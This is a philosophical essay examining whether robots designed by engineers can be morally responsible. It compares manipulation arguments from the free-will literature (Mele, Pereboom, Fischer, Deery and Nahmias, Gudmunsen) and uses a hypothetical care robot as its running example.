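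Or perhaps Diana's plan is enough by itself to rule out Ernie's responsibility. Then he should also lack responsibility in a world that is not deterministic. Kearns describes such a world, where every few seconds there is a small chance that something in the way Diana made Ernie will incapacitate him. This never occurs, and he does everything she planned. Even if this Ernie is not responsible, it is unclear why ordinary people in a deterministic world would also lack responsibility. Mele's defence of the second premise relied on the past and the laws of nature settling Ernie's whole life, but they don't settle it in Kearns's case.

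An incompatibilist could drop the explanation from the first premise and rely on intuition alone. Schlosser's *Manipulation and the zygote argument* attributes this proposal to the philosopher Patrick Todd. Kearns tests the intuition with other deterministic stories about Diana. In one, she miscalculates, and Ernie's life is nothing like the one she planned. In another, she makes him without predicting or planning what he will do. In a third, he discovers her plan and rebels against it. Few people other than committed incompatibilists would be sure that Ernie is unfree in these stories. Kearns infers that intuitions about the original case depend heavily on Diana's plan being secret and successful.

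Kearns is arguing against incompatibilists, but the stories are also useful for thinking about robots, because Diana makes Ernie in all of them. If he can be responsible when her plan fails, then having a maker is not enough to remove responsibility. The care robot's engineers wanted it to be punctual, and nobody planned or wanted it to break a patient's arm. That makes the robot more like the Ernie whose life didn't go as Diana planned than the one who did exactly what she wanted.

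Most people do not excuse even the original Ernie. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova gave 532 people versions of the case in which a goddess named Diane creates a man named Bill. At thirty, Bill either kills his aunt to inherit from her early or gives away an inheritance to create a homeless shelter. Some participants read that Diane foresaw this act with certainty, and others that she saw a 95% chance of it. In a third version, Bill was conceived in the ordinary way. Cova combined ratings of Bill's responsibility, his blame or praise, and what he deserved into one score from −3 to 3.

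When Diane foresaw the act with certainty, 88% of participants still gave Bill a score above zero. But design reduced his blame for the killing. The average score was 2.73 when he was conceived in the ordinary way, 2.23 when Diane saw a 95% chance, and 1.90 when she was certain. The last two scores did not differ significantly, so design seems to lower blame even without determinism. Design made no significant difference to the score for the good deed.

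Cova's explanation is that people hold someone responsible for what comes from his "deep self", the values he really has, and find it easier to believe that good deeds come from there. The data only partly support this. Participants also thought the designed Bill's good deed came less from his deep self, but they gave him just as much credit for it.

These results cannot settle whether Ernie is responsible, but they fit poorly with Hakli and Mäkelä's explanation of the common intuition that robots are not moral agents. If people excused robots just because someone designed them, we would expect them to excuse Bill too. Perhaps people excuse robots for another reason, such as a belief that robots lack feelings.

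### One act or a whole life

Diana originally wanted only one thing from Ernie. Gudmunsen reports that Todd and several others therefore think Ernie should be excused only for that act and the values behind it. Suppose Diana wanted him to sell a certain house at thirty, and he also cheated a friend at nineteen, which she didn't care about. She helped cause the cheating by making the zygote Ernie grew from, but that alone seems a poor excuse for it.

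Mele answers by revising the case so that Diana wants an agent who will do everything Ernie does, and she makes Ernie accordingly. If her plan excuses him for the sale, it also excuses him for everything else he does.

A design that excuses a robot for one act may leave it responsible for others. Suppose a company secretly gives its care robot a strong motive to recommend the company's own painkillers. That motive might excuse the recommendations, but it wouldn't excuse the robot for mocking a patient who is slow on the stairs. The design argument works only if the design excuses everything the robot does, as in Mele's revised case. The excuse can extend that far in Mele's case because Diana foresees and intends every act, which no engineer could do.

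Hakli and Mäkelä would say that engineers don't need such foresight, because the robot's basic goal guides all its learning and therefore all its later behaviour. But a robot with a very general goal still has a great deal to decide for itself, and its engineers may have had no view about what it would decide. To excuse the robot for all its acts, Hakli and Mäkelä have to show that the goal's influence on an act is enough to excuse the robot for it, and the same principle would excuse a great many humans.

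### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom, who thinks that nobody is ever to blame in the sense most philosophers have in mind, uses designers more like human engineers. Fischer, in *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, describes the 2014 version of what Pereboom calls the four-case argument. In each case Professor Plum decides to murder White for his own advantage, does so, and meets the conditions that leading compatibilists set for responsibility. The cases differ in how he comes to reason selfishly:

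1. Neuroscientists intervene directly in Plum's brain, briefly strengthening his natural egoism, and they know this will lead him to kill.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly often, though not always.
3. Plum's community trained him to reason in this way.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world who often reasons selfishly.

Pereboom judges that Plum is not responsible in the first case and finds no relevant difference between any case and the next. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and that nobody in a deterministic world is. In comparing the first two cases, he argues that it does not matter whether the programming happened seconds or forty years before the murder.

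The details of the first case are still in dispute. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson 2015) says that Pereboom considerably weakened the argument in response to criticism from Demetriou, and argues that he did not need to.

The second case is the closest to a robot's. As Gudmunsen points out, these neuroscientists are fallible and know only some things about Plum's future dispositions, whereas Diana can predict everything Ernie does. Plum also has the general ability to govern his conduct by moral reasons, and he does not kill because of an irresistible desire. The care robot that put its schedule before a patient's arm might be like this. It could often act on moral reasons, but its engineers had given it a strong tendency to put punctuality first, and in those circumstances it followed that tendency instead.

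Gudmunsen also counts "artificial servants" as a design case. These are imaginary artificial persons whose programmers make them find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans. Gudmunsen quotes the philosopher Chomanski, who argues that this programming is manipulative because it leaves the servants with essentially one career they could bring themselves to choose and disregards their ability to reason about it. This is a plausible complaint about the programmers, but wronging someone does not always excuse what she later does. Parents who push their daughter into medicine by spoiling every alternative may treat her badly, but she is still to blame if she falsifies a patient's records.

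### The objection from genes and upbringing

Nobody chooses their genes or their early upbringing. Suppose a human nurse breaks a patient's arm through impatience. She was born with a quick temper and grew up in a house where the slowest child went without dinner, and these influences explain a good deal of what she did. Most people would still blame her. But if the care robot is blameless because factors beyond its control gave it its character, then she seems to be blameless for the same reason.

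This is the main objection to the design argument, and Hakli and Mäkelä raise it themselves. Behdadi and Munthe, in a passage that Gudmunsen quotes, put it as a dilemma about definitions. A condition that rules out machines because someone designed them will not distinguish them from humans, so it threatens the idea that humans are the standard examples of moral agents. The objection shows only that designed robots and ordinary humans seem to be either both responsible or both not responsible, unless someone can find a difference between them.

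Hakli and Mäkelä need a difference between the second case in Pereboom's series, programming at the start of life, and the third, training by a community. Other philosophers stop the argument at a different point or accept its conclusion. The table compares these positions, assuming that the robot has all the other capacities needed for responsibility.

| View | Plum, altered as he decides | Plum, programmed at the start of life | An ordinary adult, if determinism is true | The robot |
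| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pereboom | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| Frankfurt and Watson | Can be responsible | Can be responsible | Can be responsible | Can be responsible |
| Fischer | Not responsible | Can be responsible | Can be responsible | Can be responsible |
| Libertarians | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible | Can be responsible only if its choices are undetermined |
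| What the design argument needs | Not responsible | Not responsible | Can be responsible | Not responsible |

### Pereboom: nobody deserves blame

Pereboom accepts that either both humans and designed agents can be morally responsible or neither can, and he concludes that neither can be. He means responsibility in the sense of basic desert, where blame is deserved regardless of any good it might do. Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* summarizes his position. On this view, we do not deserve blame for actions determined by factors beyond our control, and the kinds of indeterminism that libertarians propose would not make us deserve it either.

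On this view, the design argument's conclusion about robots is true but uninteresting. The care robot does not deserve blame for the broken arm, but neither would the impatient nurse. Pereboom also thinks that we could keep most of our moral practices without basic desert. According to Fischer, Pereboom would give up resentment and indignation but keep a forward-looking form of blame. People could still tell the nurse that she did wrong and expect her to change. If the robot could understand the same criticism and improve because of it, people would have the same reason to criticise it.

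Hakli and Mäkelä say they want to assess robots without first settling whether humans meet the conditions for responsibility, and they allow at the outset that robots might be responsible when humans are not. But they conclude that robots are not responsible in the sense in which people take humans to be. If humans are not responsible in that sense either, the robots' engineering does not explain why they lack responsibility, because they would lack it however they had got their characters.

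### Frankfurt and Watson: both can be to blame

Frankfurt and Watson also treat humans and designed agents alike, but hold that both can be responsible. On their view, Plum can be to blame even in the first case, as long as the neuroscientists leave his capacities intact.

Many people find this hard to believe about manipulated adults, but it is easier to believe about agents designed from the start. In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer uses an example to make it seem natural. John and Mary use contraception, but it fails, and they have a son, Ernie, who does something significant thirty years later. The fact that they tried to avoid a pregnancy plainly does not affect his responsibility. Now suppose they wanted a baby, or wanted one with particular traits. Finally, suppose they had sex at a certain moment because they believed this would lead their son to do that same thing at thirty,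 and they intended him to do it. Fischer finds no point at which the parents' wishes begin to matter to Ernie's responsibility, so Diana's should not matter either.

In another story, Mary goes to a reproductive centre where a random-number generator decides whether she gets the only available zygote. She gets it, and a robot with no mind or plans implants it overnight. Fischer then replaces the robot with Diana, who has detailed intentions for the child, Ernie, and leaves everything else the same. Again Fischer sees no reason why this should change what Ernie is responsible for as an adult.

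Fischer says these stories lead to a stalemate and does not claim that they prove Ernie responsible. People who start with Diana tend to excuse Ernie and then doubt whether anyone else is responsible, while those who start with John and Mary tend to hold him responsible and stop worrying about Diana. The zygote argument doesn't show which starting point is right, so each story weakens the other. The design argument has the same weakness if its only support is that a designed robot seems blameless, since one could equally start with a responsible human and change how she came to exist in small steps.

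Schlosser thinks that focusing only on the zygote hides an important difference. To get what she wants, Diana must put Ernie's zygote in a time and place where circumstances will interact with his traits exactly as she plans, at every step for thirty years. John and Mary may want the same thing, but they have not matched the circumstances of their son's life to his character in this way.

Schlosser distinguishes the circumstances that form a person in childhood from those that bring out a character he already has. If Diana arranges an occasion on which Eduard, a normal adult, makes a promise and breaks it, he is as much to blame as if the occasion had arisen by chance, because he was already the sort of person who would break it. But if she arranges all the circumstances of his life, including the ones that form him, Schlosser thinks this affects his freedom and responsibility.

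This distinction is relevant to how engineers train a robot. They control much of what forms its character if they choose its goals and also build the simulated wards where it learns to pursue them, but much less if it learns mainly from real patients, whom nobody selected for the purpose. So even if Schlosser is right, the conclusion would apply to some designed robots more than others.

### Fischer: excuse the manipulated adult, blame the designed one

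Fischer is less sure than Frankfurt about the first case. The neuroscientists make Plum more selfish for a moment, but a strong selfish urge need not be irresistible. Fischer therefore suggests that Plum might be responsible for the murder though much less blameworthy, or perhaps not blameworthy at all. Pereboom replies that someone who is responsible for doing wrong must be to blame for it.

Fischer is also sometimes inclined to excuse Plum in the first case but not in the second. This verdict relies on Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that people act from a way of reasoning they have made their own by taking responsibility for it. In the first case, the neuroscientists replace the reasoning Plum has made his own. In the second, they give him his starting dispositions and then leave him alone, and he grows up and takes responsibility for the reasoning he has. Everyone starts with dispositions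 they did not choose, and Fischer thinks responsibility depends on what they do with them.

Pereboom objects that the neuroscientists could also program Plum to take responsibility. Fischer answers that this would not count as taking responsibility unless Plum's view of himself was based on the evidence in the right way, and admits that this part of the theory needs more work.

On this view, a robot designed from the start is like Plum in the second case. Once the care robot had taken responsibility in the same way, it could be to blame for the broken arm. But if a technician had remotely heightened its concern for punctuality just as it was lifting the patient, it would be like Plum in the first case, and Fischer could excuse it. He could do so only because the technician had interfered with a robot that already had its own way of reasoning.

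Fischer thinks it is sometimes reasonable to insist that two cases differ even when nobody can say exactly how. Defenders of the design argument might say the same about robots and humans, but this defence does not suit Hakli and Mäkelä well, because they give intuitions little weight as evidence. Fischer has also identified a difference between the first two cases, even if the account of it is incomplete, whereas Hakli and Mäkelä have yet to identify one between the second and the third.

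In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility*, a later discussion of Mele, Fischer (2021) again argues that compatibilists can answer the zygote argument. He also offers an explanation of why the argument appeals to people even though it fails.

### Could a robot make undetermined choices?

Libertarians about free will hold that people are sometimes free, and that a free choice can't be determined by anything beyond the person's control. They can agree with Pereboom that none of the four versions of Plum is responsible and still blame the impatient nurse, because they think her choice, unlike Plum's, was open until she made it. To apply this view to robots, they need to know whether a robot's choices could be open in the same way.

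Engineers can easily build a machine whose behaviour is undetermined, if physics allows undetermined events. Suppose the care robot's reasons for slowing down and for hurrying are equally strong, and a radioactive decay detector breaks the tie. If it hurries, nothing in its program or its past determined that it would. But this looks more like bad luck than a free choice, and Sripada has already objected that randomness only makes an agent less predictable.

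Kearns's version of Ernie, who might collapse at any moment, shows that it matters where the indeterminism occurs. This Ernie's future is open only because he may stop functioning. Whenever he does act, he does what Diana planned. A robot with an unreliable battery has an open future in the same way, and nobody would call it free for that reason. A libertarian needs the choice itself to be open and up to the agent.

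Alternatives may not be the important thing either. Pereboom imagines Joe, who is considering an illegal tax deduction. He could refrain only if he first paid closer attention to his moral reasons. Without Joe's knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that would make him cheat if he paid that much attention. He never does, so the device stays inactive, and he cheats. Joe seems to be to blame, though his only alternative was to pay closer attention, and he had no idea that this would have spared him blame. Pereboom concludes that it matters more whether an action has its source in the agent. If that is right, engineers would have to make a robot the source of its actions, not just give it several possible futures.

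Libertarians disagree about what makes an agent the source of a choice, and the *Précis* distinguishes three kinds of theory. On *event-causal* theories, earlier events, such as having a desire or a belief, cause the choice without determining it. The robot with the decay detector comes close to fitting this account. Pereboom objects that the agent disappears. If a woman's moral and selfish motives are equally strong, and the earlier events leave open which she will act on, then nothing about her settles what she decides. The objection applies equally to the robot. If event-causal libertarians can answer it for a brain, there is no obvious reason their answer wouldn't also work for a machine with undetermined events in the right place.

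On *non-causal* theories, a free decision needs no cause. Pereboom suspects that these theories either reintroduce causes under another name or leave the agent without enough control. Engineers cannot cause a robot to make an uncaused decision. They could at most build a robot that is able to make one, and these theories don't explain how.

On *agent-causal* theories, a person is a substance with the power to cause decisions without anything determining her to do so. Pereboom grants that this power might give her the control that responsibility requires, but argues that it does not fit our best physical theories. Human bodies develop from parts that obey the laws of physics, and engineers assemble machines from such parts too. If people can have this power, an agent-causal libertarian needs a reason beyond a machine's physical parts to deny that engineers could build an agent that has it.

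Johnson argued that nobody could know whether a machine was undetermined in the way humans are. This is a fair point about evidence, but it gives libertarians only a reason to doubt that robots choose freely, and that reason does not depend on the robots being designed. An engineer could give a robot its initial motives, and even make it 95% likely to hurry, while leaving the choice open. A nurse's genes and childhood might influence her in the same way. If her choice can still be free, being designed does not rule out the robot's choice being free.

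### Does the kind of determination matter?

Hakli and Mäkelä answer the objection from genes and upbringing by granting that external factors may well determine human characters too, but arguing that what matters is the *kind* of determination. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the design argument must excuse everyone in a deterministic world.

But someone can agree that only some kinds of determination remove responsibility and still press the objection. Compatibilists such as Frankfurt and Fischer would ask why engineering removes it and upbringing doesn't. Hakli and Mäkelä liken engineering to manipulation, and say that one could try to argue that robots are "necessarily manipulated". In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, in a passage that Gudmunsen quotes, they say that agents can be autonomous in a deterministic universe if their choices come from "their own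 authentic goals and values". So they have to explain why a robot's goals cannot be authentic.

If their reason is that engineers installed the goals, they are restating the claim that the objection challenges. If their reason is that the robot can't shed those goals, they have identified a real difference between some agents and others, but not one that separates designed agents from ordinary humans. The revised Ernie can shed his goals even though Diana planned his every act, while the father who bribes an examiner out of love for his daughter can't shed that love.

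The reply therefore does not meet the objection. Hakli and Mäkelä could try to distinguish the robot from the nurse by saying that somebody chose the robot's character but not the nurse's genes. But they have said that their argument does not depend on the programmers being intentional agents, so they would first have to withdraw that claim.

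## Whether a designer differs from evolution, upbringing and chance

Suppose Hakli and Mäkelä did withdraw that claim, and argued that the robot is blameless because other agents, rather than blind forces, settled its character. Some compatibilists already defend this kind of view about people. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* explains its appeal by comparing Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed, with Bernie, who is exactly like Ernie except that his zygote formed in the ordinary way. Many people think Ernie is less responsible than Bernie. A theory that excuses Ernie because another agent manipulated him can explain this difference, but a theory that excuses people only when their powers of reflection are bypassed cannot, because Ernie had no such powers when Diana made him.

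Such a theory still has to explain why agents are special, and one answer is that they use things as tools. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2*, a survey of these views, describes Herdova's proposal that Ernie is Diana's tool, whereas ordinary people are nobody's tools. One agent can become another's tool in several ways. The user may covertly ensure, without the other's consent, that it acts in certain ways, or may have a vested interest in its acting that way. When enough of these conditions hold, the tool is less responsible for what it does, and may not be responsible at all.

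By Herdova's criteria, the care robot is hardly its makers' tool when it hurts a patient, though it is very much their tool when it lifts one well. The makers wanted it to lift patients safely and finish its round on time. They did not want it to break anyone's arm, and they did nothing to ensure that it would. So the fact that companies sell robots as tools does not by itself establish the design argument's conclusion.

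### Causal sources

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias gave a more exact answer in 2017. They start from an interventionist theory of causation, in which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. An action has many causes in this sense. They call the cause with the strongest connection to the action its *causal source*, and hold that an agent acts freely only if that source lies in the agent's own reasoning.

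Tierney and Glick's *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* sets out the account with two cases that go back to Mele. Danny's parents conceived him in the usual way. At thirty he finds a wallet containing $500 and the owner's identity card, thinks about returning it, and decides to keep the money. Manny lives exactly the same life, but Diana made his zygote so that he would keep the money.

Each man's decision causes his theft, since he would have returned the wallet if he had decided to. But the connection is weak, because either man might have lost his nerve if a police officer had appeared. Diana's connection to Manny's theft is much stronger, because she would have adjusted her plan slightly to allow for the officer. She is therefore the source of Manny's theft. Nothing in Danny's past would have compensated for such a change. The state of the world before his birth did lead to his theft, but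 if circumstances had been slightly different, it might have led to almost anything.

William James described the underlying contrast in 1890. If a card lies between iron filings and a magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, whereas Romeo looks for another way to reach Juliet if a wall separates them. Natural causes similarly do not adjust when something blocks a result, while designers who are good at their work look for another way to achieve it.

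Deery and Nahmias compare causes in two respects, which Tierney and Glick name reliability and stability:

- **Reliability:** keep the circumstances fixed and vary the cause. A cause is more reliable if a wider range of changes to it predicts what happens to the effect.
- **Stability:** vary the circumstances. A cause is more stable if it goes on predicting the effect in more of them.

The causal source is the cause that does best in both respects, and two causes can tie.

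### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company wants its care robot to recommend the company's painkiller to a certain patient one afternoon. Two factors might explain whether the patient gets the recommendation. One is the company's plan to promote the painkiller or not, and the other is the robot's decision at three o'clock to recommend it or not. Each factor has only two settings, so they are equally reliable, and the choice between them depends on their stability.

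Now imagine 100 altered versions of the afternoon. In each version, a factor scores a point if switching it would switch the outcome.

In a hypothetical case, the company designed one robot tightly and another loosely. It made the painkiller outweigh everything else the first robot cares about, and it would have adapted that robot to any obstacle it could foresee. It gave the second robot a slight liking for the painkiller, otherwise left it to weigh each patient's needs, and made no provision for obstacles.

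| Altered circumstances | Number | Tight design: plan | Tight design: decision | Loose design: plan | Loose design: decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different weather, a cheaper rival drug, a patient with an allergy | 80 | 80 | 80 | 45 | 80 |
| A foreseeable obstacle, such as a patient asleep at three o'clock | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fire alarm that empties the ward for the day | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
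| **Total** | **100** | **95** | **80** | **45** | **80** |

If the patient is asleep, the robot's decision at three o'clock to recommend the painkiller has no effect. But the company would have built the tightly designed robot to come back at four, so the company's plan still works. The plan scores 95 and the decision scores 80, so the company is the causal source of the recommendation.

With the loosely designed robot, by contrast, the patient's needs determine what the robot does in 35 of the first 80 versions, whatever the company had planned, so the plan scores nothing in those versions. The decision scores 80 and the plan scores 45, so the robot is the source of its own action.

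So there can be a real difference between a designer and natural selection, as Hakli and Mäkelä need. But the difference is one of degree, and it depends on how much the designer foresaw and how far the designer would have gone to get the same result. Deery and Nahmias accept this, and would say that Manny can be responsible for the theft if Diana could not ensure it. In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, they later argued that determinism does not even make perfect prediction possible, though the manipulation argument assumes that it does. No one planned to break the arm, so on this account the robot's makers are unlikely to be the source of what the robot did.

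### The pothole and the hired killer

Tierney and Glick object that the best explanation of an event need not identify who is to blame for it. Suppose a careless, distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole and the distraction were both necessary for the crash, but the pothole might predict it across a wider range of circumstances. The pothole would then be the causal source and the driver would not be to blame, which is absurd. The same problem arises if the most stable cause is a careful truck driver whose heavy vehicle made the crash worse.

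Deery and Nahmias could reply that the pothole explains the crash but not the driver's inattention, and that their account covers actions, not all their consequences. This seems right about the pothole, but Tierney and Glick have another case in which the disputed event is itself an action. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons the boss's enemy at dinner one Thursday. The boss's decision is the more stable cause, because the assassin, once hired, would go ahead despite rain or a cold, and if she failed the boss could hire someone else. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause, because she chooses the method, the day and the hour, while the boss chooses only whether to hire a killer and which one.

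Each way of settling this conflict has a cost:

- If a source must do best in both respects, the murder has no source and nobody is responsible.
- If stability takes priority, only the boss is responsible.
- If reliability takes priority, only the assassin is.
- If doing best in either respect is enough, both are responsible. But Manny's decision is just as reliable as Diana's, so he becomes a source of his theft too.

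Deery and Nahmias might instead allow an agent to be a source to some degree. That handles the boss and the assassin well, but it removes the contrast between Manny and Danny, whose decisions are equally strong causes of what they do. Likewise, in the worked example, the robot's decision scores 80 under both designs, and only the company's score changes.

Tierney and Glick conclude that the account is better at showing where to intervene than whom to blame. Filling in the pothole would prevent more crashes, and changing the company's plan would stop the tightly designed robot from pushing painkillers. As with the driver, it does not follow that the robot is blameless.

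### Does the designer have to intend the act?

A pothole has no intentions, and Robyn Repko Waller's 2014 condition makes intention the test. According to Gudmunsen, who quotes it in the thesis, Waller holds that a person deserves less praise or blame for an act than she otherwise would if

1. another agent effectively intends her to do it,
2. that agent brings it about by intervening, and
3. she did not intentionally get the other agent to intend it.

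The last clause deals with people who arrange their own manipulation. A man who pays a hypnotist to make him insult his brother at a wedding is no less to blame for the insult.

Applied to robots, this condition can reduce praise without reducing blame. Engineers intend their care robot to lift patients gently, so it deserves less praise when it does, but nobody intended it to break an arm, so the condition gives no reason to reduce its blame for that. The design argument would then be most successful where people care least about it, since hardly anyone worries about who deserves credit for a safe lift.

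Ordinary judgements do seem to depend on intention. In experiments by Murray and Lombrozo and by Phillips and Shaw, people tended to treat a manipulator as the cause of someone else's act, and as responsible for it, when she had intended the act. They did so less, or not at all, when she had caused the same act unintentionally.

Fischer thinks that a creator's intentions long before an act are irrelevant to whether the agent is responsible for it, and he uses stories about planned and unplanned children to support this view. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* likens the kind of design he accepts to Leibniz's theological determinism, in which God also intentionally causes what people do, but only through what he does at the beginning.

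Gudmunsen agrees with Fischer about intentions and supports the point with another story about Diana. To produce Ernie, Diana has to implant the zygote in his mother, Mary. Diana foresees that this will change Mary's values and lead Mary to do something twenty years later. She doesn't want this to happen but implants the zygote anyway. Gudmunsen judges that Diana still manipulates Mary, and concludes that an agent can undermine someone's autonomy by accident.

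Gudmunsen's thesis therefore proposes a condition called *Agentless Sources*, which keeps Deery and Nahmias's idea of a causal source but drops Waller's requirement of intention. Under this condition, someone is not autonomous in doing something, and cannot be responsible for it, if another agent's action is the causal source of her doing it. Potholes, storms and genes are not agents, so they never excuse anyone in this way.

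Hakli and Mäkelä were missing this condition, which separates most robots from most humans. But it leaves out intention, and Gudmunsen quotes Fischer's complaint that it is "completely obscure" why an agent's involvement should matter if that agent had no relevant intentions. Suppose a technician accidentally leans on a switch and makes a robot callous, while lightning does the same to an identical robot. It is hard to believe that only the first robot could have an excuse.

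Gudmunsen could answer that an accident is rarely a causal source. A slight change in the technician's posture would have left the robot unaffected, and nobody would have corrected for it. This is a good answer, but it undermines the story about Mary. Diana would have adjusted her plan to make sure Ernie did what she wanted, but she had no reason to do the same with Mary, so she may well not be the source of what Mary does. It seems that stable influence over another agent's particular acts usually comes from wanting those acts, so intention matters after all, at least indirectly.

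The hired killer is a problem for Gudmunsen too, because a mafia boss is an agent. If stability takes priority, the boss's order is the source of the killing and the assassin is innocent. Gudmunsen expects that someone could settle how to weigh reliability against stability. One possibility is to rank reliability first and use stability only to break ties. The assassin would then be responsible, since she chose the details, while Diana would still be the source of Manny's theft. But if the boss had specified the poison, the day and the hour, the two decisions might tie on reliability, and the greater stability of the boss's decision would excuse the assassin, even though detailed orders do not usually excuse murder.

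Mele imagines a version of the case in which Beth, the philosopher who acquired Ann's values overnight, gets them by passing through an electrical field instead of from brainwashers. Mele thinks she loses her autonomy either way. Gudmunsen thinks she keeps it in the electrical field unless somebody arranged for her to pass through it. Gudmunsen compares her to someone born in Nazi Germany, who is still responsible despite being unlucky in their surroundings. The comparison is imperfect because a person who grows up in a bad society has years to respond to it, while the field changes Beth instantly. People who excuse Natalie, the kind woman whom a freak storm made murderous, will probably want to excuse this Beth too.

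### Parents and indoctrination

Everyone grows up under the influence of other agents, so a condition like Gudmunsen's might excuse everyone. Gudmunsen gives two reasons to think that it doesn't. Parents and teachers are the causal source of only some of what most people do, such as certain habits and tastes, and someone can lack autonomy in those matters but still be responsible in general. People also have drives that evolution gave them. Another agent is the source of a woman's action only if it influences the action more than her own reasoning does, and more than drives such as hunger and fear do. A robot usually has no drives except those its makers gave it, so nothing competes with the design.

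Gudmunsen also denies that having a child is like designing one. Parents start a process, but chance, cell biology and evolution determine which genes the child gets. The decision to conceive therefore predicts hardly anything the child will do. Similarly, the organisers of a fair lottery don't determine who wins.

Indoctrination is different, and Gudmunsen accepts that someone indoctrinated from birth by a cult or a nationalist youth programme would probably not be autonomous in much of what she did, and so would not be responsible in general. The condition can also plausibly distinguish between the actions of one indoctrinated person. If a young man turns away a sick stranger because his cult's leaders drilled him to shun outsiders, they may be the source of his cruelty, but they are not the source of his theft if he steals from a fellow member against everything they taught him.

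Devoted parents are a harder case. Suppose a couple are determined to raise an honest daughter. They tell her stories about honesty, and when the stories bore her they rely on their own example. When a friend starts teaching her to lie, they move her to another school. Like the company promoting its painkiller, they would have found a way in almost any circumstances. At thirty she finds a wallet and returns it. If her parents' efforts predict this in 95 of 100 altered circumstances and her own decision predicts it in 80, her parents are the source of her honest act and she cannot take credit for it. Her neighbour, whose parents never cared how he turned out, gets full credit for doing the same.

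Gudmunsen could reply that real parents never have this much control. That is probably true, but then the daughter's credit depends on her parents having been less effective than they hoped. A better reply is that they taught her to see the point of honesty, so she would lie to hide a friend from a murderer, while the young man would shun outsiders whatever reasons he encountered. This seems to be the important difference between education and indoctrination. But it is a difference in how the two now respond to reasons, and engineers could build a robot that responds to reasons as the daughter does.

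### Evolved and randomly produced characters

If only agents can take away a robot's autonomy in this way, engineers could preserve it by letting something else, such as chance, form the robot's character. Gudmunsen discusses Musiał's suggestion that designers could pick an artificial person's desires at random, but objects that whoever writes the list of possible desires still has a great deal of influence. For example, if nineteen of the twenty desires on a list are forms of obedience, a single random draw will produce an obedient robot 95% of the time. Engineers could instead generate desires at random without a list, but Gudmunsen doubts that the result would be a coherent agent.

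Simulated evolution looks more promising. In a system called Avida, digital organisms reproduce, mutate and compete. Researchers have used it to evolve a complex logical function out of simpler abilities, some of which were a handicap until the function was complete. In 2011 Clune and colleagues added the ability to help others with a similar genome at a cost to oneself. Organisms with this ability did better than both the original organisms and those that helped indiscriminately. So a simple kind of favouritism towards relatives can evolve in software.

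Gudmunsen does not count these organisms as autonomous. The researchers chose the possible mutations and built the environment to test a particular hypothesis, so they still influence the results too much. Autonomous organisms would need a much richer world, with features such as changing temperatures, land and sea, so that no way of life stayed the best for long. They would also need simulated physics detailed enough for them to evolve new kinds of body, perhaps including something like a brain. The engineers would have to leave most of this to automatic processes and not steer the outcome.

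Even then, somebody has to choose which world to run. Suppose engineers generate 10,000 environments and 10,000 simple organisms. Gudmunsen thinks that picking the ones most likely to evolve brains may undermine the autonomy of whatever evolves, and recommends picking at random.

By the causal-source test, this worry seems exaggerated. Picking a world because brains are likely to evolve there predicts almost nothing about whether one of its inhabitants will keep a promise or break an arm. But if a company ran a thousand simulations and sold only the most docile robots, its preference for docility would explain the result about as well as if it had written docility into the code, because if one run had gone differently, it would have picked a robot from another. Companies that sell care robots would almost certainly select in some such way, because they could not sell whatever happened to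 evolve. How much influence a designer keeps when using evolution therefore depends on what the designer selects for and how persistently.

Suppose that engineers did hold back, and a robot evolved a character that nobody had aimed at. Would this character be the robot's own, if an identical one chosen by an engineer would not be? The evolved robot had no more say in its character than the designed robot did. To treat them differently, one has to think that responsibility depends partly on whether somebody else controlled one's character, and not only on how much control one has. This view has some appeal, since a woman might be far more disturbed to learn that a stranger had steered her whole life than to learn how much of it was luck. But she may be disturbed by the stranger's presumption, which gives her a complaint against him, though it is less clear that it excuses what she did to other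 people.

The evolved robot would not meet Hakli and Mäkelä's conditions for responsibility either if it had a goal it could not shed, since they count such a goal as compelled whatever produced it. Someone who adopts Gudmunsen's condition to defend the design argument therefore has to give up part of that argument.

### Randomness in choosing

Chance might also enter later, when a finished robot decides what to do. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders appeal to this kind of randomness when they call some artificial agents free. In their view, these agents are not deterministic and could have acted differently, since they interact with their surroundings and adapt to them. They do not infer that such machines are responsible. They think a machine can be the source of morally good or bad actions but cannot be to blame for them, because it lacks the relevant psychology.

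Defenders of the design argument reply that a random event is not an intention. A woman who rolls a die to decide between two acts is responsible for the result because she chose to go by the die, but a machine goes by its random-number generator because its makers built it that way. They add that randomness only selects among the options the machine considers. If its design leads it to consider only ways of harming a patient, picking one at random does not make it free.

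The point about options is convincing. The comparison with the die is weaker because it assumes that a robot's own choice to use a die would not count. If two patients call at once and the care robot has equal reason to go to either, it might toss a coin for the same sensible reason a nurse would. Denying that this reason is the robot's own assumes that design has already taken away its autonomy.

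Randomness is also a problem for causal-source accounts. In the example of the tightly designed robot, the company's plan scored 95 and the robot's decision scored 80. Suppose engineers add a device that takes over at random in a fifth of the circumstances, spread evenly across the three groups. If the device acts after the robot has decided and overrides its decision, both scores fall by a fifth, to 76 and 64, and the company is still the source. If the device acts before the robot decides and determines the decision, the plan's score falls to 76 but the decision's score stays at 80. The robot is now the source of its action, even though the device has only added noise to its deliberation.

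Nobody should think that this noise makes a blameless robot culpable. Deery and Nahmias can answer that the source must lie in the agent's reasoning, and noise is not reasoning. But the robot still reasons exactly as before in four-fifths of the circumstances, so it is still odd that its responsibility for the recommendation there should depend on what would have happened in the other fifth.

### What each theory would ask of a designer

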